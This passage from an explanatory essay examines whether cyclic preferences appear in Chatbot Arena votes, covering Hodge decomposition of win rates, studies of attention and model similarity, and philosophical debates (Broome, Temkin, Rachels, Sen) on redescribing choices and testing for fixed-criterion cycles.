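Visitors know what they need, but unless the question mentions it, the site has no record of it.

Each question also produces new answers, so a particular answer rarely appears in more than one vote. Researchers therefore group the votes by chatbot. When they report that chatbot A beats chatbot B 60 percent of the time, the figure is an average over many people and questions.

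### Splitting win rates into two parts

Researchers usually look for a cyclic component in these win rates instead of counting cycles. They start with the *log odds* of a win, the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log odds equal the difference between two scores. Going round a loop from A to B to C and back to A, the differences cancel:

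(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves that scores can exactly reproduce the win rates if and only if the log odds add up to zero around every loop. When they don't, the *Hodge decomposition* splits the log odds into a part that scores can reproduce and a cyclic part.

Suppose A beats B 73 percent of the time, B beats C 73 percent, and A beats C 62 percent.

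| Pair | Win rate | Log odds | Part from scores | Cyclic component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 73% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B over C | 73% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A over C | 62% | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |

The log odds around the loop add up to 1.0 + 1.0 − 0.5 = 1.5. If each pair has the same number of votes, the decomposition assigns a third of this, 0.5, to each step of the loop. The remaining log odds equal the differences between scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. With more chatbots, a least-squares fit finds the best scores, and the cyclic component is the part of the log odds they don't explain.

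Researchers express the size of the cyclic component as a percentage of the sum of squared log odds, giving more weight to pairs with more votes. Here the sum is 1 + 1 + 0.25 = 2.25, and the cyclic component contributes 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, or a third. There is still no majority cycle, because A beats both B and C, and B beats C. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* shows that, with equally spaced scores and a loop in this direction, a majority cycle requires a cyclic component more than twice the gap between neighbouring scores. In this example, it would have to exceed 1.0 for C to beat A.

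Random error also produces a cyclic component, because win rates estimated from a limited number of votes differ from the true ones. *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (2017) treats this component as mainly noise and outliers, and uses it to find unreliable comparisons. The size of the cyclic component is therefore informative only when compared with the size that noise alone would produce.

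### A majority cycle that depends on two votes

In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) looked for majority cycles in an early release of 33,000 Arena conversations with 20 chatbots. They found one near the bottom of the ranking, where RWKV-4-Raven-14B beat ChatGLM-6B by 20 votes, ChatGLM beat GPT4All-13B-snoozy by two, and GPT4All beat RWKV by two.

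They did not test whether this cycle was more than noise, and the margins suggest that it was not. If one person who voted for ChatGLM over GPT4All had chosen GPT4All instead, the two would have tied. Two equally good chatbots with ten decisive votes between them would finish at least two votes apart about three times in four.

The published results imply that, among the 20 chatbots, only four of the 1,140 possible sets of three formed a majority cycle. All four cycles include ChatGLM's two-vote win over GPT4All, so changing one vote would have removed every cycle.

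However, a lack of clear majority cycles doesn't establish that the chatbots have a true order. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, notes that the usual tests assume transitivity, so they can find evidence against it but can't confirm it. Toyoda's test instead assumes a violation and checks whether the data rule it out. But it requires the same number of comparisons for every pair, and Chatbot Arena deliberately pairs closely matched chatbots more often.

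### A cyclic component larger than noise

Xing found stronger evidence of a departure from Bradley-Terry scores in a later release with 57,477 comparisons between 64 chatbots. Xing dropped ties (31 percent of the votes) and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, then kept the largest group of chatbots connected by the remaining pairs. This left 32 chatbots, 74 of their 496 possible pairs, and 15,001 votes.

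The cyclic component made up 4.2 percent of the total. To estimate how much of that could be noise, Xing fitted Bradley-Terry scores and simulated 2,000 datasets from them, with the same number of votes per pair. The cyclic component averaged 2.5 percent in the simulated datasets and was rarely as large as in the real data (p = 0.008). A single score per chatbot therefore does not fully explain the votes, although noise alone would produce more than half of the measured cyclic component.

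The departure is small. The best scores lose about 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, or 0.0013 bits after a correction for noise. For two evenly matched chatbots, the corrected loss is equivalent to getting the win rate wrong by about two percentage points.

The result remained significant when Xing required at least 50 votes per pair (p = 0.046) or 200 (p = 0.008), but it also depends on how one treats ties. When ties counted as half a win for each side, the p-value rose to 0.06, and the excess was no longer significant once the analysis also included pairs with few votes. Xing suggests that ties are uninformative votes that dilute the pattern. But some ties may be judgements that two answers are equally good, and those belong in any estimate of what voters prefer.

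Xing also divided the votes by type of question. The cyclic component was largest for coding, at 8.1 percent compared with an expected 4.5 percent, but coding had too few votes for a reliable test (p = 0.088). For creative writing it was 4.1 percent, compared with an expected 2.9 percent, and for mathematics it did not exceed the expected level.

### Uneven attention as a possible cause

Xing proposes that the cyclic component arises because people pay more attention to some comparisons than to others:

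log odds of choosing A over B = attention × (quality of A − quality of B) + bias

Here "quality" means how good the voter would judge each answer to be after considering everything relevant. A win rate near 50 percent may mean that two answers are equally good, or that one is much better but the difference is hard to see. If voters paid the same attention to every pair, their level of attention would only stretch or shrink all the scores, but if it varies between pairs, scores may no longer fit the votes.

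In one version of Xing's example, there is no bias, and A, B and C have true qualities of 2, 1 and 0.

| Pair | Difference in quality | Attention | Actual win rate | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| B over C | 1 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |

This could happen if B and C were laid out alike, which made C's mistakes easy to see next to B, while A was organised differently and was harder to compare with either. The majority prefers the better answer in every pair. But B wins 64 percent of its comparisons overall and A wins 60 percent, because B beats C by a large margin. Bradley-Terry scores follow the overall win rate, so they put B first.

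Uneven attention alone cannot produce a majority cycle. Inattention moves a win rate towards 50 percent but never past it, so the majority still prefers the better answer in every pair. A majority cycle would also require a bias that changes from pair to pair. If Xing's explanation is right, voters' underlying preferences could still be transitive despite the cyclic component.

Some evidence suggests that Arena voters miss differences. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students recheck a sample of votes, spending three to five minutes on each and looking up facts. The original voters preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B in 81 percent of cases, while two of the students preferred it in 89 and 87 percent. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to voters making mistakes and overlooking factual errors. This supports the idea that closer attention makes verdicts more lopsided, but it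 is not evidence that attention varies between pairs in the way needed to produce a cyclic component.

The breakdown by question type also provides only weak support. Xing argues that coding answers are the hardest to evaluate, so the excess should be largest there. But mathematical answers also take effort to check, and mathematics showed no excess.

Xing proves that win rates alone do not separate quality, attention and bias. Response times might help, as they did in the experiments with gambles. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so their speed indicated the size of the difference in a way that a single choice did not. Their sensitivity to the same difference also varied by a factor of six.

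### Combining different questions

Xing warns that combining votes from many people on many questions can itself create a cyclic component, and that the analysis covers only pairs the site chose to show often. To see how much combining questions can matter, suppose half of the questions are about programming. On these, chatbot A beats B 88 percent of the time, B beats C 88 percent of the time, and A beats C 98 percent of the time. On the other half, all three chatbots are equally good. The Bradley-Terry model fits each half exactly, so neither has a cyclic component.

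With the two halves combined, A beats B 69 percent of the time, B beats C 69 percent, and A beats C 74 percent. Bradley-Terry scores that fit the first two figures would put the third at 83 percent. The cyclic component is 4.3 percent, about as large as the one Xing measured, although this example includes no inattention, noise or cyclic preferences.

Differences between questions can be this large. Chiang and colleagues had an AI judge compare GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b on 30 questions from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97 percent of the time on programming games in Python but only 53 percent of the time on film recommendations.

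### Chatbots that resemble each other

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) later offered another explanation. It analyzed 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 chatbots and found that votes between closely related chatbots were more lopsided than the chatbots' scores predicted. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7 percent of its direct comparisons with Llama 3 8B, whereas their results against the same other chatbots implied it would win 60.3 percent.

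The researchers measured this as a multiplier on the log odds, relative to votes between unrelated chatbots. The multiplier was 1.37 for two versions of the same chatbot, 1.26 for two sizes from the same generation, and 1.12 for other chatbots from the same company. A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate from 70 percent to 76 percent.

Bakshi and colleagues explain this with an old idea from the study of choice. When two options are nearly identical, people compare the few details that differ, and the better option wins clearly. Personal taste matters more when the options differ in many ways. In the newer of two releases that included the chatbots' answers, similar wording predicted the effect so well that knowing which chatbots were related added little.

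They regard their result as evidence against Xing's account, because similar answers should be harder to tell apart and so produce more even votes. The result is a problem for the account if similarity makes people inattentive. But Xing's formula does not specify which pairs receive more attention, so it can also describe people who notice differences more easily when the answers are otherwise alike.

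Like uneven attention, these multipliers can create a cyclic component but not a majority cycle, because they change the size of a lead without reversing it. Bakshi and colleagues also report that models designed to represent cycles, including the general preference model, predicted new votes almost no better than ordinary scores did. If strong cycles between chatbots were common, such models should have had an advantage. The researchers' own correction for related chatbots improved predictions, mostly by handling ties better, but hardly changed the leaderboard's order.

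Bakshi and colleagues found that the multipliers for two versions of a chatbot were 1.32 on coding questions and 1.35 on others, and those for two sizes were 1.12 and 1.29. These results do not support a special role for coding. They also sorted questions into 20 topics and gave each chatbot a separate score for each topic, but the multipliers remained. Broad differences in topic therefore do not explain the effect, although differences within topics or between voters still could. Bakshi and colleagues say they cannot separate differences between voters from the effect of similarity on a single voter.

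### Why these votes cannot show a fixed-criterion cycle

Looking for cycles in one person's preferences requires separating the votes by person. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that the Arena data it uses do not identify voters, and that one person may have cast several votes. Some releases do identify them, since Bakshi and colleagues grouped votes by voter to estimate their margins of error, but they did not look for cycles in individual voters' choices. Most people's votes would reveal little, because the early figures average fewer than three votes per person, spread over more than 50 chatbots.

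The site's newer design makes it easier to follow a visitor across several votes. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes a release of 140,000 conversations that labels votes from the same session, which probably come from one person. After each vote, two new chatbots continue the conversation, which includes the winning answer. About 30 percent of votes come after the first in a session. The earlier answers affect the results, since Gemini chatbots won less often in later votes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet won more often. Three votes from one session would therefore differ in both the question and the preceding conversation.

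A visitor could vote for chatbot A over B, B over C and C over A without having cyclic preferences. The three votes would involve six different answers, two from each chatbot, so a visitor who gave every answer a fixed score could still vote this way. This could happen even if the visitor asked the same question three times, provided the chatbots wrote new answers each time.

More votes could measure precisely how far the pooled win rates depart from one score per chatbot, and might reveal a majority cycle that noise could not explain. This would help predict how often one chatbot will beat another, but it would not show whether any individual had cyclic preferences. To find that out, the site would have to collect repeated judgements of complete triads from the same visitor under one criterion.

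## Whether every cycle can be explained away by redescribing the comparison

Suppose a site did collect such judgements, and one visitor kept preferring A to B, B to C and C to A under the same instruction. A sceptic could still say that the visitor must have wanted something different in the last comparison, so the three choices don't conflict. But the sceptic could say this about any cycle. We could count response A as one option when it is compared with B and a different option when it is compared with C, and do the same for B and C. The three comparisons would then involve six different options, each appearing once, so no choices could form a cycle and everyone's preferences would be transitive whatever they chose.

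### Broome's limit on redescription

The philosopher John Broome raised this problem in the 1991 book *Weighing Goods*, using an example that Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, discusses at length. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering. But when the choice is between home and mountaineering, he goes mountaineering. Maurice explains that turning down the mountains to stay at home would make him look like a coward. He therefore sees four options instead of three, and ranks them from best to worst:

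1. Home, when the alternative is Rome
2. Rome
3. Mountaineering
4. Home, when the alternative is mountaineering

All his choices fit this ranking. But Broome asks, "Where will it all end?", because anybody with a cycle could split their options in the same way.

Broome counts two options as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If the wish not to look like a coward is a good enough reason, Maurice has four options and no cycle; otherwise he has three options and his preferences are irrational. Broome also suggests a second rule, which lets people draw any distinction they like but requires them to be indifferent between the options if the distinction gives them no reason to prefer one. Both rules lead to the same conclusion about Maurice.

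Either rule requires a view about which reasons are good. Broome uses this against *moderate Humeanism*, the view that people may rationally prefer anything to anything, as long as their preferences are consistent. A moderate Humean cannot reject any distinction as irrational, so Broome argues that they must accept every pattern of choices. Mamou replies that decision theorists start with a description of the options, assume that it includes everything the person cares about, and only then check whether the person's preferences are consistent. Maurice may list three options or four, but he can't claim that both lists are complete.

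Redescribing the comparison defends the theory, but somebody still has to choose the description. Mamou calls for a separate theory of how to choose it, and Hudík, in *When x Becomes x′*, observes that choice theorists have so far relied on intuition.

For chatbot responses, Broome's rule at least rules out the relabelling in the first paragraph. A user who receives response A reads the same words whichever response the judge rejected, so the user has no reason to value A differently. "A-against-B" and "A-against-C" are therefore the same option.

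### Reasons that come from the other options

Sometimes the alternatives do matter. *Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen, 1993) argues that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. In an example of Sen's that Mamou retells, a guest chooses between two desserts and the host gets the other one. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but when offered a big and a small apple, politely takes the small one. These choices form a cycle, but they aren't foolish, because taking the big apple is rude only when it leaves the host with a small one.

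Judges of chatbot responses rarely have reasons like this, because nobody has to use the response the judge rejects. However, a judge can learn something about one response by comparing it with another. Suppose C contains a serious error that the judge notices only next to A, which gets the same point right. B doesn't mention the point. The judge prefers B to A and C to B, each time for the friendlier tone, but prefers A to C after noticing the error.

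An experimenter could prevent this kind of cycle by having the judge read all three responses before comparing any of them. The judge would then know about the error from the start and prefer B to C, which gives the ranking B, A, C.

### Temkin and Rachels on cycles that are correct

Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin go further than Sen. They argue that A can really be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, because different factors may be relevant to different comparisons.

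Rachels (1998), in *Hedonic Value*, describes nine headaches. The first is an agonising five-minute migraine, and the ninth is a mild headache that lasts a day. Each headache after the first is somewhat milder than the one before but lasts about twice as long. Rachels argues that each is worse than the previous one, because doubling the duration outweighs a modest drop in intensity. But the ninth is not worse than the first, and most of the migraine sufferers Rachels asked preferred the ninth. On this account, differences in intensity always matter, but they matter far more once they become large.

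Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good – A Small Taste*, makes a similar argument and distinguishes two views of value. On the *Internal Aspects View*, how good something is depends only on its own features. Each option could then have a score, and "better than" would be transitive. On the *Essentially Comparative View*, the relevance or weight of a feature can depend on which alternative the option is compared with, so a cycle is possible.

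Temkin has put two questions to thousands of people and estimates that over 95 percent would choose a slightly more intense pain over a slightly milder one that lasts two, three or five times as long. A similar share would rather have one extra mosquito bite a month throughout a very long life than two years of torture. Yet enough trades of the first kind lead from the mosquito bites to the torture. Temkin used to conclude that "better than" is not transitive, but now claims only that transitivity and these two popular judgements cannot all be right.

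One response is to distrust the judgements. *Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example to the acyclicity* attributes the cycle to a mental shortcut based on how similar the options are. If so, the judgements may be a poor guide to which pain is worse, but people would still have cyclic preferences.

Handfield objects in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity* that Temkin's examples change the set of available options from one comparison to the next. A may be better than B when only those two are available, and worse when C is available too. If all three stay available throughout, "better than" can be transitive even if value depends on the alternatives. To apply the same idea to chatbots, a judge could read all three responses before comparing any two.

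Another familiar objection is that people with cyclic preferences would pay a little for each swap and end up with less money and the same thing they started with. Rachels replies that a sensible person would foresee this and refuse to trade, even for something better.

### Whether "better" is transitive by definition

Broome replies more directly to Temkin and Rachels, arguing that "better than" is transitive because of what it means. On this view, calling A better than B, B better than C and C better than A is a contradiction, just as it would be with "taller". Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl defend the same claim for comparatives in general. They quote an older example about an invented word, "glof". If John is glofer than Mary, and Mary is glofer than Fred, we can tell that John is glofer than Fred without knowing what "glof" means.

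Temkin accepts that people can use "better" in this way, but points to another use, in which "A is better than B" means there is most reason to rank A above B, given everything relevant to comparing them. Whether that relation is transitive depends on what the reasons are, and a definition cannot settle it. Rachels adds that even if transitivity is part of the concept, we might need to revise the concept, as physicists revised their concept of time when Einstein rejected universal time.

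A precise relation can be cyclic, and the threshold rule is one example. Handfield applies the same rule to height and weight, calling one object "more ertnog" than another if it is at least two inches taller, or if their heights differ by less than two inches and it is heavier.

Choosing in a cycle can be the best strategy. Poddiakov, in *Are mathematicians, physicists and biologists irrational?*, describes four dice numbered so that each die rolls higher than the next two times in three, and the last rolls higher than the first just as often. A gambler who bets on the likelier winner in each pair will choose in a cycle and make money.

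Dorr and colleagues could answer that "more ertnog" and "usually rolls higher" are not true comparatives, because nothing has a degree of ertnogness. But a judge could still choose responses by such a rule. If "better" is transitive by definition, then the judge doesn't always choose the better response, but the judge's preferences could still be cyclic.

### One criterion or two

Suppose a user asks what it means that their cat has kidney disease, and a judge has to pick "the better answer". Response A is accurate but cold, B is slightly less accurate but warmer, and C is less accurate than B but warmer still. The judge picks B over A and C over B for their tone, but A over C for its accuracy. The threshold rule would produce the same cycle with tone in place of length.

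On one view, the criterion changed. The instruction to pick the better answer did not say in what respect, so the judge had to supply a criterion, and used tone in two comparisons and accuracy in the third. The ranking is C, B, A on tone and A, B, C on accuracy, so no cycle remains. Broome claims that the meaning of "better" rules out cycles. If he is right, the charitable reading of three sincere verdicts is that the judge meant "warmer" twice and "more accurate" once.

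On the other view, the judge had a single criterion, how well an answer would serve this user, and accuracy decided the verdict only when the gap in accuracy was large. The judge would have picked A over B if B had contained a dangerous error, so it was not judging by tone alone. Splitting the verdicts into two rankings also leaves the original question unanswered, because the user needs one response and nothing about the user determines which ranking to follow.

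The choices fit both descriptions. In *Sources of Transitivity*, Muñoz shows this with the example of Temkin deciding whether to buy a fireplace. An $800 fireplace seemed better than none, and a more comfortable one for $1,100 seemed worth the extra $300. But $1,100 seemed too much to spend on a fireplace, so having none was better than having the expensive one.

Muñoz gets the same cycle by giving each option a fixed cost and level of comfort and applying one threshold rule to cost throughout, so we don't have to say that cost became more important in the last comparison. Muñoz also points out that a model in which values shift with the alternative can reproduce any ranking that such a rule produces.

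It is more useful to ask whether somebody could identify the criterion without knowing which two responses the judge was comparing. In the example of the three users who asked about vaccines, the child's needs existed before the chatbot wrote any answers and apply to every pair, so that cycle is only apparent. In the cat example, we know that tone will decide between A and B only because they are close in accuracy. Calling tone "the criterion" for that pair restates part of the judge's rule, so this is better classified as a fixed-criterion cycle.

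### Testing a redescription

A redescription is informative only if some result could have counted against it. Experimenters can check this in three ways.

Analysts can rule out explanations invented to fit the choices by writing the criterion down before the judge chooses. In the example about the cat, one response in each pair is more accurate and the other is warmer, so an analyst who sees the choices first can find a criterion for each pair that fits any of the eight possible sets of three choices. A criterion written down beforehand predicts one winner per pair, and criteria assigned by coin flip would get all three right only one time in eight.

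Whoever writes down the criterion should also do so before seeing the responses, as Weng and colleagues did with their checklists. Otherwise, they could write "tone" for the pairs that are close in accuracy and "accuracy" for the rest. Those labels would predict the choices perfectly, but only because they restate the judge's threshold rule.

The experimenter can also show the judge all three choices afterwards and ask about them. A judge who takes one back probably made a slip or changed their mind. If the judge says that the first two choices were for a frightened owner and the last was for a veterinary student, the requirement changed. But if the judge stands by all three for the same user, that is evidence of a fixed-criterion cycle, and it rules out explanations that the judge doesn't recognise.

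Mamou describes a similar test that the philosopher James Dreier proposed for Maurice. Maurice's preferences are rational if he cares that staying at home would mean turning down mountaineering, and irrational if he hasn't noticed the cycle or doesn't care. According to Dreier, if Maurice does care, he should also prefer "home, when the alternative is Rome" to mountaineering, although nobody could offer him that choice.

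Mamou objects by describing Mauricette, who makes the same three choices, but because she gets homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home. Her choices seem just as reasonable, but nothing suggests that she has the extra preference Dreier looks for. An experimenter who asks judges only about one suspected reason could likewise miss the real one, so it is better to ask an open question first.

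Judges can also be wrong about their own reasons, as the readers swayed by an assertive tone probably were. One precaution is to offer some judges a false explanation of their choices. If they accept it as often as other judges accept the suspected explanation, the judges' agreement is not evidence that the suspected explanation is right.

Finally, a good redescription should predict new choices. If Maurice is afraid of looking like a coward, he should also choose white-water rafting over staying at home, and he should stay at home if nobody will ever know that he could have gone mountaineering. Sen's guest should take the big apple if the host has already eaten. The label "A-against-B" applies to only one pair, so it predicts no other choices and fails this test.

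For chatbot comparisons, the recorded criterion should improve predictions of people's choices even when the predictor, whether a person or a model, can already see both responses. Suppose 100 people compare A with C, and half are vets who care only about accuracy, while the other half are owners who care only about tone. A predictor who can't tell the vets from the owners can expect to get no more than 50 choices right, but one who can tell them apart can get all 100. If all 100 people instead follow the threshold rule, they all choose A, so recording "accuracy" next to each choice doesn't improve the predictions.

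This test works best on one judge at a time, because people may disagree about how large a gap in accuracy is too large to ignore. In a group whose members disagree, a note that accuracy decided a comparison would help predict the choice even if every member had cyclic preferences. A single judge's threshold may also vary from day to day, so a small improvement in predictions would not be enough to show that the criterion had changed.
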